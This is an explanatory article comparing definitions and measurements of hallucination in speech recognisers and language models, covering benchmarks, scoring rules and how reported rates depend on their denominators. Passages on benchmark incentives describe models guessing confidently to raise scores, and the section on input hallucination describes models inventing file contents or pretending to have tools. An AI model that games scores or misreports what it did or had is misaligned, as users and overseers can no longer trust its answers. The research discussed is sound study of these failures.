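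| Researchers | What counts as a hallucination | UrbanSound8K | FSD50K without speech and music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% | not tested |
| Aparin and colleagues | A clip that passes Whisper's default filter | 95.98% | 73.6% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text left after a stricter filter | 76.08% | 21.35% |

The two groups that used FSD50K filtered it slightly differently, but that can hardly explain a difference of 52 percentage points. A published rate for non-speech audio therefore means little unless the researchers also state their filter.

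A high hallucination rate can come mostly from short outputs rather than whole invented sentences. Wang and colleagues found that Whisper wrote the single word "so" for 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips, and that only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. A few outputs are not clearly wrong. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a recording of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog". This is a hallucination under their rule, though someone writing subtitles for the deaf might put something similar.

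### Fewer hallucinations and less speech

A system that never writes anything would score perfectly on these tests. Wang and colleagues nearly produced such a system when they retrained Whisper's entire decoder, the part that produces the text, on non-speech recordings paired with empty transcripts. Its hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 99.97% to 0.01%, but its WER on real speech rose to 100%. When they retrained only three of the decoder's twenty attention heads (components that determine which parts of the input influence each word), the hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, and the WER on clear audiobook recordings rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

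Without retraining the model, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suppress a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies hallucinations. Doing this for every recording cut the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 76.08% to 0.87%, but the system rejected 10.5% of the clear audiobook recordings as containing no speech. A gentler version cut the hallucination rate to 2.74% and rejected 2.86% of the clear recordings. Their comparison of these results with Wang and colleagues' 15.51% is unfair because the two groups count hallucinations differently. The unmodified model's rate is 76% by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's count and almost 100% by Wang and colleagues'.

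Aparin and colleagues also altered Whisper's internal activity, which reduced the hallucination rate they measured from 86.88% to 27.33%. The same change raised the share of wrong characters in one set of Chinese recordings from 9% to 60%. A hospital that chose a speech recogniser by its hallucination rate alone could end up with one that drops or garbles what patients say.

### Invented words in real speech

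Most people use speech recognisers on recordings of someone talking, where invented words can appear next to correct ones. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators listened to 3,611 short recordings from companies' earnings calls, read transcripts from seven recognisers, and marked any words with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Under this definition, a hallucination need not be fluent or change the meaning, so a stray "okay" counts, but "miller made her" for "millimeter", which sounds similar, does not. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.87.

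On average, 30.9% of the transcripts contained a hallucination. This figure doesn't indicate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers picked recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most. The collection is more useful for testing other measures. Some transcripts with a WER of only 6.25% contained a hallucination, yet would have counted as sound under Frieske and Shi's first threshold. Perplexity was also unreliable for detecting hallucinations, because the invented words were often as fluent as the real ones.

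Atwany and colleagues use a language model as the judge instead of thresholds. They show OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the reference transcript and the machine's transcript, and ask whether the latter contains a hallucination, some other error or no error. Their hallucination error rate (HER) is the number of transcripts with a hallucination divided by the number of transcripts tested. These are some of their results for Whisper large-v3:

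| Recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Speech with noise designed to cause errors | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The medical and court recordings have almost the same WER, but the judge found hallucinations more than three times as often in the court recordings. The WER for air traffic control is misleadingly high because it counts "23" as an error when the reference transcript has "two three".

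HER depends on the judge, however. GPT-4o mini's agreement score with a human was 0.60, not far below the 0.71 between humans, but Atwany and colleagues measured agreement only on transcripts with a WER above 60%, where hallucinations should be easier to spot. On Whisper's transcripts in HALAS, GPT-4o mini flagged 63% of the transcripts in which annotators had marked a hallucination, and only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained a marked hallucination. Some of those false alarms may reflect a difference in definition, since a judge that reads only two texts can't check the audio for similar sounds.

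### "Take the medication" and "skip the medication"

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who says "take the medication" and a recogniser that writes "skip the medication". The one wrong word reverses the instruction. Under Frieske and Shi's test, this would probably not count as a hallucination, because two of the three words are right and the transcript is therefore still related to the speech.

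Koudounas and colleagues' benchmark, called SHALLOW, gives each transcript four separate scores, all of which rise as the errors get worse:

- The lexical score covers added, replaced and missing words. It is 0.5 × the proportion inserted + 0.3 × the proportion substituted + 0.2 × the proportion deleted, because the researchers consider inventions worse than omissions.
- The phonetic score averages three measures of how different the two texts sound.
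- The morphological score combines changes in sentence structure (40%) with mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation (60%).
- The semantic score estimates how far the meaning has changed, with a weight of 25% for short stretches of words and 75% for the whole sentence.

The researchers tried SHALLOW on medical speech transcribed by Microsoft's Phi-4 model:

| Speaker's words | Machine transcript | WER | Lexical score | Semantic score |
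|---|---|---|---|---|
| i can not rotate my neck | i can rotate my neck | 17% | 3.33 | 60.79 |
| it is hard to see things | it is hard to say things | 17% | 5.00 | 60.11 |
| took 62 and 35 cc well | took 62 and 335 cc well | 11% | 3.33 | 42.44 |
| i feel lightheaded | i feel light headed | 67% | 22.50 | 8.51 |

(The third example continues "with yellow nipple", and its scores are for the full sentence.)

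The semantic score is clearly better than WER at distinguishing the reversed symptom from the harmless space in "light headed". It does less well on the third example, which appears to be a note about a baby's feeds. The transcript makes one feed almost ten times too large, yet this error scores lower than the confusion of "see" with "say". The score measures change of meaning, which is only loosely related to danger.

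SHALLOW also uses the word "hallucination" too loosely. Koudounas and colleagues define hallucinations as fluent transcripts "completely unrelated" to the sound, but their scores also cover grammatical slips and plain mishearings, such as "cat" for "cut". The scores therefore describe all of a recogniser's errors rather than how often it invents text. They can still help a developer choose between systems. Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Canary have almost the same average WER (14.20% and 14.26%), but Whisper does worse on the lexical score, at 6.74 against 5.43.

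### Whether a loop is a hallucination

Frieske and Shi classify loops separately from hallucinations. Atwany and colleagues do the same in the five-category version of their scheme, but the three-category version they use to calculate HER has no separate category for loops. Barański and colleagues (2025) explicitly disagree with Frieske and Shi and count looping as a type of hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) also count it as one in *Careless Whisper*, a study of harmful hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts. They adopt Ji and colleagues' broad definition and describe repeating loops as a common trait of hallucinations.

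There is a reasonable argument for each choice. A loop often starts from words the speaker said, so the reader can recover the meaning and will notice the error. But the speaker did not say the repetitions, and some loops have nothing to do with the speech. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), a sentence about an unpopular officer named Boyd becomes "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". HALAS sensibly gives annotators separate labels for loops of words that were in the speech and loops of words that were not.

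Leaving loops out of the hallucination count lowers the reported rate much more for some recordings than for others. In Barański and colleagues' main test on non-speech audio, 9.1% of the hallucinations involved looping, so leaving those out would lower the rate from 40.3% to 36.6%. In another test, they added 30-second sounds before or after real speech and detected hallucinations in 44.5% of the files. Loops appeared in 76.2% of these, and without them the rate would be about 11%. This second test probably exaggerates the importance of loops, because the researchers detected other hallucinations only if they matched a list of common phrases.

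The hallucination rate also depends on whether a study counts words or transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues count inserted words, so a loop of fifty words adds fifty errors, whereas HER would count the transcript once. For speakers with Indian accents, Whisper large-v3 inserted words at a rate of 9.62%. Loops made up 43% of these insertions, stray function words such as "the" made up 48%, and invented content that altered the meaning made up 9.3%. The rate is about 5.5% without the loops and 0.9% if only invented content counts. When the researchers blanked out parts of recordings, loops accounted for 86% of Whisper's 51,797 inserted words.

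If Koenecke and colleagues had not counted loops, their hallucination rate would be lower, but the share of hallucinations they class as harmful would probably be higher, since they describe loops as potentially confusing and sometimes harmless to the meaning. Their breakdown by type of harm does not list loops separately, so readers cannot calculate the size of these changes.

A definition of hallucination can also include transcripts with no invented words. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) counts sustained loops as hallucinations, along with cases where the recogniser translates the speech or obeys a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. It also counts the loss of most of what the speaker said, but treats ordinary omissions as plain errors. Wang and colleagues' fully retrained Whisper had a hallucination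 rate of 0.01% on street sounds but a WER of 100% on speech, so under this definition it would probably count as hallucinating in nearly every recording of a person talking.

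## Language models: false statements and unwarranted guesses

When a chatbot answers a question from memory, an evaluator has no recording or article to check the answer against. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

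The definitions used for summaries don't work when a language model answers a question. If the question were treated as the source, nearly every answer would be an extrinsic hallucination, even if it were correct, because a question seldom contains its own answer. Some researchers therefore check answers against facts about the world instead, and some check them against the model's training text. Others ask whether the model had good enough grounds to answer at all.

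### The world and the prompt

A frequently cited 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues divided language models' hallucinations into two groups. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a factuality hallucination contradicts or fabricates facts, and a faithfulness hallucination is inconsistent with the user's instructions, the context, or its own logic.

| Group | Inconsistent with | Example |
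|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Known facts | Joe Biden became US president in 2020 (he took office in January 2021) |
| Factuality | Nothing real (a fabrication) | A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist |
| Faithfulness | Instructions | A guess at a birthday, when the user said to answer only if the model knew it |
| Faithfulness | Context | "Paris", when the user's document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the question is about the document |
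| Faithfulness | Its own logic | A calculation whose last line contradicts the working |

The Biden example comes from another survey, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). The bookshop and Olympics examples come from Bang and colleagues, and the calculation example is made up.

The scheme suits the way people use chatbots, because its two groups cover both a request to summarize a contract and a follow-up question about what the law says about it. An evaluator needs only the prompt and a reliable reference work, and can apply the scheme without knowing how the developer built the model. Most users don't care how it was built either, since a wrong year for a tax rule leads them to the same mistake whether the model invented the year or took it from an old web page.

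The birthday example in the table is real and belongs in both groups. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so each answer was false and also broke the instruction. An evaluator who adds the two groups together has to decide whether to count each answer as one hallucination or two.

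This problem is minor. Bang and colleagues raise a more basic one, which is that somebody has to decide what the facts are, and on some questions that decision is controversial.

### A right answer with nothing behind it

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had tried a fourth time and given the right date. Under a factuality definition, only the first three answers would be hallucinations, although the model was presumably guessing every time.

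On a rival view, a hallucination is an assertion made without adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces a version of this view to Augenstein and colleagues (2024), who held that factuality needs an outside standard, whereas hallucination depends on whether a response matches the evidence the model should have used. Kim and colleagues' requirement of confidence is related but narrower, since they apply it only to wrong answers.

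The argument for counting unwarranted guesses as hallucinations, even when they are correct, is that people rely on a chatbot for more than one answer. A model that always guesses when asked for an unknown birthday will be right about once in 365 times. If only false statements count as hallucinations, that correct guess is a success, but the user who receives it has no reason to be suspicious and will probably trust the next date too.

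It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has grounds for an answer. One test is to ask it the same question several times. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that is good evidence of guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct number is 1.

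Developers may have better ways of finding out whether a model is guessing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a "surprising number" of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If hallucinations are unwarranted guesses, those cases are faults even where the answer was right.

### Training data in place of a source

One way to make "grounds" more precise is to equate them with the model's training data. Bang and colleagues do this to separate hallucination from factuality altogether. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes, and an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt.

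In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and its answer is that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. Paris had already hosted the 2024 Games when Bang and colleagues wrote, so the answer is false. But it agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination.

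Their reason is that a developer can't tell from a single count of false statements which remedy to use. A developer can fix an out-of-date answer by giving the model newer information, for instance by letting it search the web, but the remedy for an invented bookshop is to teach the model to decline to answer.

Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is false. Training data contains many errors and conspiracy theories, and Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat them. Under this definition, a chatbot that recommends a useless cure from a web forum in its training data has not hallucinated. The distinction may help the developer diagnose the fault, but the patient is no better off than if the chatbot had made up the cure.

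The definition also changes the meaning of existing terms. Bang and colleagues say they are keeping Ji and colleagues' two categories, but their intrinsic hallucinations include statements that the prompt neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues called the invented "Nigel Goldsmith" in a summary an extrinsic hallucination, but Bang and colleagues would apparently call it intrinsic.

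Li and colleagues go further and count some true statements as hallucinations. Their general definition covers responses that seem plausible but are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected", which a true and relevant answer is not. They then add a special case that they call procedural hallucination. Let D be the set of all true statements about the world, and X the facts in the training data. A response is a procedural hallucination if it meets two conditions:

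1. Every statement s in the response belongs to D.
2. For every such s and every x in X, x does not support s.

The formula expresses the rival view. They argue that a model that produces such a response is right only by coincidence, so nobody should rely on it.

The formula classifies some correct statements as hallucinations because it tests each training fact separately. Suppose one document gives a chemist's birth date as 1 January 1950 and another says that she won a prize in June 1990. A model can combine the two to say correctly that she was 40 when she won, but neither document supports that statement alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the models solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. Presumably no training text contained the solutions, so on a literal reading the correct solutions would be hallucinations.

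The formula also covers too little. It requires every statement in the response to lack support, so one well-supported truth among twenty lucky guesses exempts the whole response. Li and colleagues probably intended something more sensible, since their explanation also mentions flawed reasoning, but the formula has no term for reasoning.

### Whether an outsider could apply it

Showing that a statement has no support in the training data requires searching all of that data for the statement, its paraphrases and translations, and passages that imply it. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. When a developer does, an outsider can search for a sentence, but failing to find it does not prove that nothing in the data supports the statement.

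Bang and colleagues get round this with two substitute tests. In the first, they assume that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and generate 5,000 short questions from its better articles, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A wrong answer counts as a hallucination, because the model should have learned the right one. In the second, they make up names, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal, and ask the model about them. Any details it supplies count as hallucinations.

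The second test is convincing because an outsider can be sure, without seeing the training data, that no text in it describes the animal, as long as the researchers check that nobody else has used the name.

The Wikipedia test is closer to an ordinary factuality test than Bang and colleagues suggest. It checks answers against an encyclopedia and differs mainly in its choice of questions. If a model took a wrong answer from another website in its training data, the test would count that answer as a hallucination, even though it would not be one by Bang and colleagues' definition.

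Neither test can detect a true statement that lacks support. The Wikipedia test marks every right answer as correct, and the other test's only right answers are to decline or to say that the thing does not exist. An outsider can therefore apply a training-data definition to some false statements but has no workable way to apply Li and colleagues' formula to true ones, and even the developer would struggle to do so.

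### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) divide the plausible outputs a model might produce into valid ones and errors, and define hallucinations as errors that are plausible falsehoods. "I don't know" counts as valid, and so does a lucky guess, because the definition doesn't consider whether the model had grounds for its answer.

They then show why a model that has learned only to predict text will produce errors, even if the text contains none. The proof uses the model to sort statements. Imagine a collection in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

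error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid outputs. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total that the training text gives them. It is usually small after this first stage of training.

The inequality means that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions somebody's birthday, no pattern will reveal it, so the model can do little better than chance at telling true dates from false ones. If it names a date anyway, it will nearly always be wrong.

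One can estimate how many facts are missing from a sample by counting those that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues use this method to derive a minimum hallucination rate for a simplified case. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. It should seldom get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions capitals many times.

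This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can also teach a language model to decline, but the usual tests discourage this. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Declining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is.

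Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a passable answer that contains hallucinations. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate of over three-quarters. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors.

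### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy they propose is to tell the model how much a mistake will cost. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. Answering therefore gains an average of 0.6 points at 90% confidence but loses 0.6 points at 60%, where the model should decline to answer.

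The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2 points. This is an error, because a 2-point penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, gives the correct figure of 3.

In the later paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced wrong answers but also accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, every model scored better with the precaution.

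That held even when mistakes carried no penalty, but the researchers had changed the precaution in that case. They had instructed the model always to answer, so it gave the better of its two answers instead of declining.

The four models without the precaution were told the exact penalty for a mistake. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero. Each would have done better by declining every question, which is strong evidence that the models were overconfident on hard factual questions.

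The scoring rule works better as an incentive than as a definition. Over many questions, guessing lowers the score, but the rule can't show whether a particular answer was a guess. A lucky guess gets the full point, and a well-founded answer that has gone out of date loses three. The rule also deducts the same number of points for every mistake on a test. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. They say penalties would ideally reflect the harm, but consider this impractical.

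### Three rates from the same hundred answers

Even researchers who agree about which answers are wrong can report very different hallucination rates. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines the other 15. Kalai and colleagues, Bang and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, would each divide the 25 wrong answers by a different number.

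| Divide by | Calculation | Hallucination rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 25 / 100 | 25% | Kalai and colleagues (2026) |
| Questions attempted | 25 / 85 | 29% | Bang and colleagues |
| Questions not answered correctly | 25 / 40 | 62.5% | Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test |

A user can use the first rate to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer, and the second to judge how far to trust an answer the model has given. The third measures how often the model answers wrongly rather than declining when it doesn't give the right answer, and it can rise when the model improves. If the model learned the answers to 10 of the 15 questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 declined. The first rate would stay at 25% and the second would fall to 26%, but the third would rise to 83%.

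The third rate is also easy to misread. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 86%. Those figures are compatible only if the 86% refers to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. The model therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6%, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website instead divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one.

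Bang and colleagues' results on the Wikipedia questions show how much the choice can matter. Bang and colleagues report the shares of questions that the models declined and answered correctly, and the rate for attempted questions. The other two rates can be calculated from these figures. The models date from 2024.

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not correct |
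|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 91.3% |

The smallest model has the lowest hallucination rate by two of the three measures, mainly because it declined five questions out of six. When it did answer, it was wrong almost half the time. GPT-4o gave by far the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. The shares of right, wrong and declined answers show all of this, which no single rate does, and readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need.

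The hypothetical model with 60 right answers and 25 wrong ones would score 60 points with no penalty for wrong answers, 35 if each wrong answer deducted 1 point, and −15 if each deducted 3. If a wrong answer harms a user three times as much as a right answer helps, that user would be better off without the model.

### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. In a false-premise test, the user says something incorrect and the model should point out the error. Anthropic does not publish a single hallucination rate.

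Input hallucination is the newest category. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news article about a related model, it covers ignoring instructions in the prompt, inventing the contents of files, and pretending to have a tool that the model does not have. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an attached report but forget to attach it, and the model might summarise it anyway. To catch this error, an evaluator has to know what files and tools the model had, because checking the summary against an encyclopedia or the training data would not reveal it.

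The 92% in the article's headline appears to come from MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. It does not mean that the model hallucinated 8% of the time, because a model can pass MASK with a false answer that matches its stated belief, and it fails if it contradicts a correct belief on request.

For factual questions, Anthropic grades each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain and subtracts the incorrect share from the correct share, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card. This is equivalent to adding one point for a correct answer and subtracting one for an incorrect answer, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly. Judging by that figure alone, the other 39.9% could be any mix of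 incorrect and uncertain answers.

A model can improve in accuracy and still get a lower net score. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when both had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, report that the company similarly ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't say by how much. OpenAI's plain-language article, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares the problem to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores nothing.

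Independent tests allow some comparison between companies, though their makers have since replaced the models discussed here. On AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model does when it lacks the right answer, Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is reversed on Vectara's summarisation test, which checks whether a model keeps to a document in front of it. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* lists them at 9.3% and 12.0% respectively. These figures gave a law firm that wanted summaries of its own files some reason to prefer GPT-5.5, and a reader with questions and no documents a stronger reason to prefer Opus 4.7.

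## Whether a single definition can cover every task

The two tests that rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in opposite orders check outputs against different things. Liu and colleagues think a single definition can cover both tests if evaluators state what they are checking against. They published their proposal in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

### A world, a view and a policy

Some researchers argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three assumptions, which usually go unstated. The first is a reference world, which determines what is true for the task and might be a document, an encyclopedia or the current state of a web page. The second is a view, the part of that world the model has access to when it answers. The third is a conflict policy, a rule for which source to follow when two disagree.

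To apply the definition, an evaluator breaks the output into claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. Liu and colleagues write W for the reference world, V for the view, P for the conflict policy and T for the function that assigns the labels. If x is the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in the output, then y is a hallucination when

T(x, c) = false, given W and P, for at least one claim c in C(y)

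The model's view, V, does not appear in this condition. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. The model has no document to consult, so its view is empty, but the claim is still false according to the official records. The view matters indirectly, because the policy has to reconcile the sources the model can see, and the view often helps explain why a model went wrong.

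Their fullest example is the earnings summary. In the article, a company called TechCorp misses analysts' expectations, and its chief executive, Jane Smith, attributes the shortfall to supply chain disruptions. The reference world is the article, the model sees all of it, and under the policy no outside knowledge can override it. The machine's summary makes three main claims:

| Claim in the summary | Label | Reason |
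|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $2.1 billion | True | The article gives the same figure |
| TechCorp exceeded expectations | False | The article reports that it missed them |
| Smith praised the company's strong performance | False | The article has her explaining a shortfall |

One false claim is enough to make the summary a hallucination. The third label is less certain than the second, because chief executives often praise their company while explaining a bad quarter and nothing in the article rules that out. "Unknown" would also be a reasonable label.

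The policy matters most when sources conflict. The proposal's main attraction is that two researchers who disagree about the Sherlock Holmes answer could settle the dispute by each stating their policy.

### A button that does not exist

Liu and colleagues also apply the definition to agents, which are models that act on their surroundings to carry out tasks. In their example, a user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent issues a command to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it will click the Submit button to complete the payment.

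Here the reference world is the web page's code, which the agent can read, and the policy is that the code takes precedence over the user's instructions. The agent's command implies that the page has a Submit button, but it doesn't, so the agent has hallucinated.

Liu and colleagues distinguish this from two other failures. An agent makes a planning error when it describes the page correctly but chooses a bad action, such as noticing that there is no Submit button and clicking "Cancel". It makes an instruction-following error when it describes the page correctly but ignores the goal, such as leaving the form to read the site's privacy notice. Developers have good reason to distinguish these failures, since a clearer description of the page might fix the hallucination but would do little for an agent that already describes the page correctly.

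However, the evaluator has to infer what the agent took to be true. The agent's written reasoning makes that easy in this example. If the evaluator had only the command, it would be hard to distinguish an agent that imagined a Submit button from one that found "Confirm Payment" but got its identifier wrong.

The distinction also conflicts with some existing usage. MIRAGE-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for agents, treats an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the instructions, the task history or what the agent can observe. Unfaithfulness to instructions largely falls outside the new definition. Researchers who adopted the definition would have to stop counting some errors they now count as hallucinations, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way of unifying existing practice.

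### Additions that the source neither confirms nor denies

A definition that counts only false claims would exclude much of what summarisation researchers call hallucination, because an extrinsic hallucination is typically a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For three of the four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, counting only the summaries that misrepresented the article would cut the hallucination rate by more than three-quarters.

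One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows the gap. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a search returns a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the two claims about the capital false and the population unknown. If the model had given only the population, its answer would have passed, even though it made up that figure too.

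The conflict policy cannot solve this problem because it only settles disagreements between sources. Even if the policy ranks the document above all other sources, an evaluator cannot use it to judge the year "2016" in a summary of an article that gives no year, since the article does not contradict that date.

For the earnings summary, Liu and colleagues come closer by adding a rule to the reference world that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". If the article is complete, whatever it leaves out did not happen, so unsupported additions are false. But this works badly for negative statements. The article does not mention a dividend, so a summary stating that TechCorp paid no dividend would count as true, even though it has no more support than any other addition.

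Treating each statement in a summary as a claim about the article would be better. "The article says that the election was in 2016" is false, and so is "the article says that TechCorp paid no dividend". Evaluators could also count unknown claims as hallucinations. Either change would restore the summarisation researchers' results, but the first changes the claims and the second changes the counting rule, so two teams with the same world, view and policy could still report different rates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unknown claims may need separate rules.

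Definitions based on training data have the same difficulty. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns models trained with a method that limits how much they can learn from any one record. It defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support. A correct fact counts as a "finetuning hallucination" if it comes from the model's general training but is missing from its later, specialised training data. The framework can treat the two sets of data as two reference worlds, but it handles "does not support" badly because an unsupported claim is unknown rather than false.

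Like Maynez and colleagues' definition, this one does not cover omissions. An earlier attempt at synthesis, *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024), uses logic to combine existing classifications of both hallucination and omission, but only for systems that turn data into text.

### Guesses that turn out wrong

Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world. They exclude planning errors and what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register uncertainty but answers confidently because its training or prompt encouraged it to. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of guessing to the way benchmarks award points.

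Their formal condition cannot make that exclusion because it uses only the claims in the output. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, each was a hallucination under the formula because it was a false claim, whatever led the model to guess. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues write, consistent with the formula, that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information".

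*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) counts overconfident guesses as hallucinations. It tests models in small worlds whose complete state a computer program tracks: rooms laid out on a grid, chess positions and the file system of a Linux machine. Some questions concern things the model could not have observed, such as the contents of a room it has not entered, and the right response is "can't determine". Of the 529 questions about the Linux machine, 107 target "uncertainty overclaim", the paper's term for a definite answer given on too little evidence.

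These questions conflict with the exclusion and also go beyond the formal definition. Suppose a model correctly guesses that an unseen room contains a key. The claim is true in the reference world, but the benchmark would presumably mark it wrong because the model could not have known. That is sensible for a test, and it brings the benchmark close to the rival view that a hallucination is an assertion without adequate grounds, which the formal definition does not express.

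An evaluator who wanted to exclude incentive errors would need some outward sign of them. Kim and colleagues offer a possible one. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in about ten paraphrases, under several instructions, one of which invites it to admit that it does not know. They then label the question:

| Result across all versions of the question | Label | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
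| At least one correct answer | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| No correct answer, but at least one expression of uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty | No |
| No correct answer and no expression of uncertainty | Confabulation | Yes |

A model gets the middle label if it guesses when asked plainly but answers "I don't know" when the prompt invites that answer. This behavior looks very much like an incentive error, and the test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

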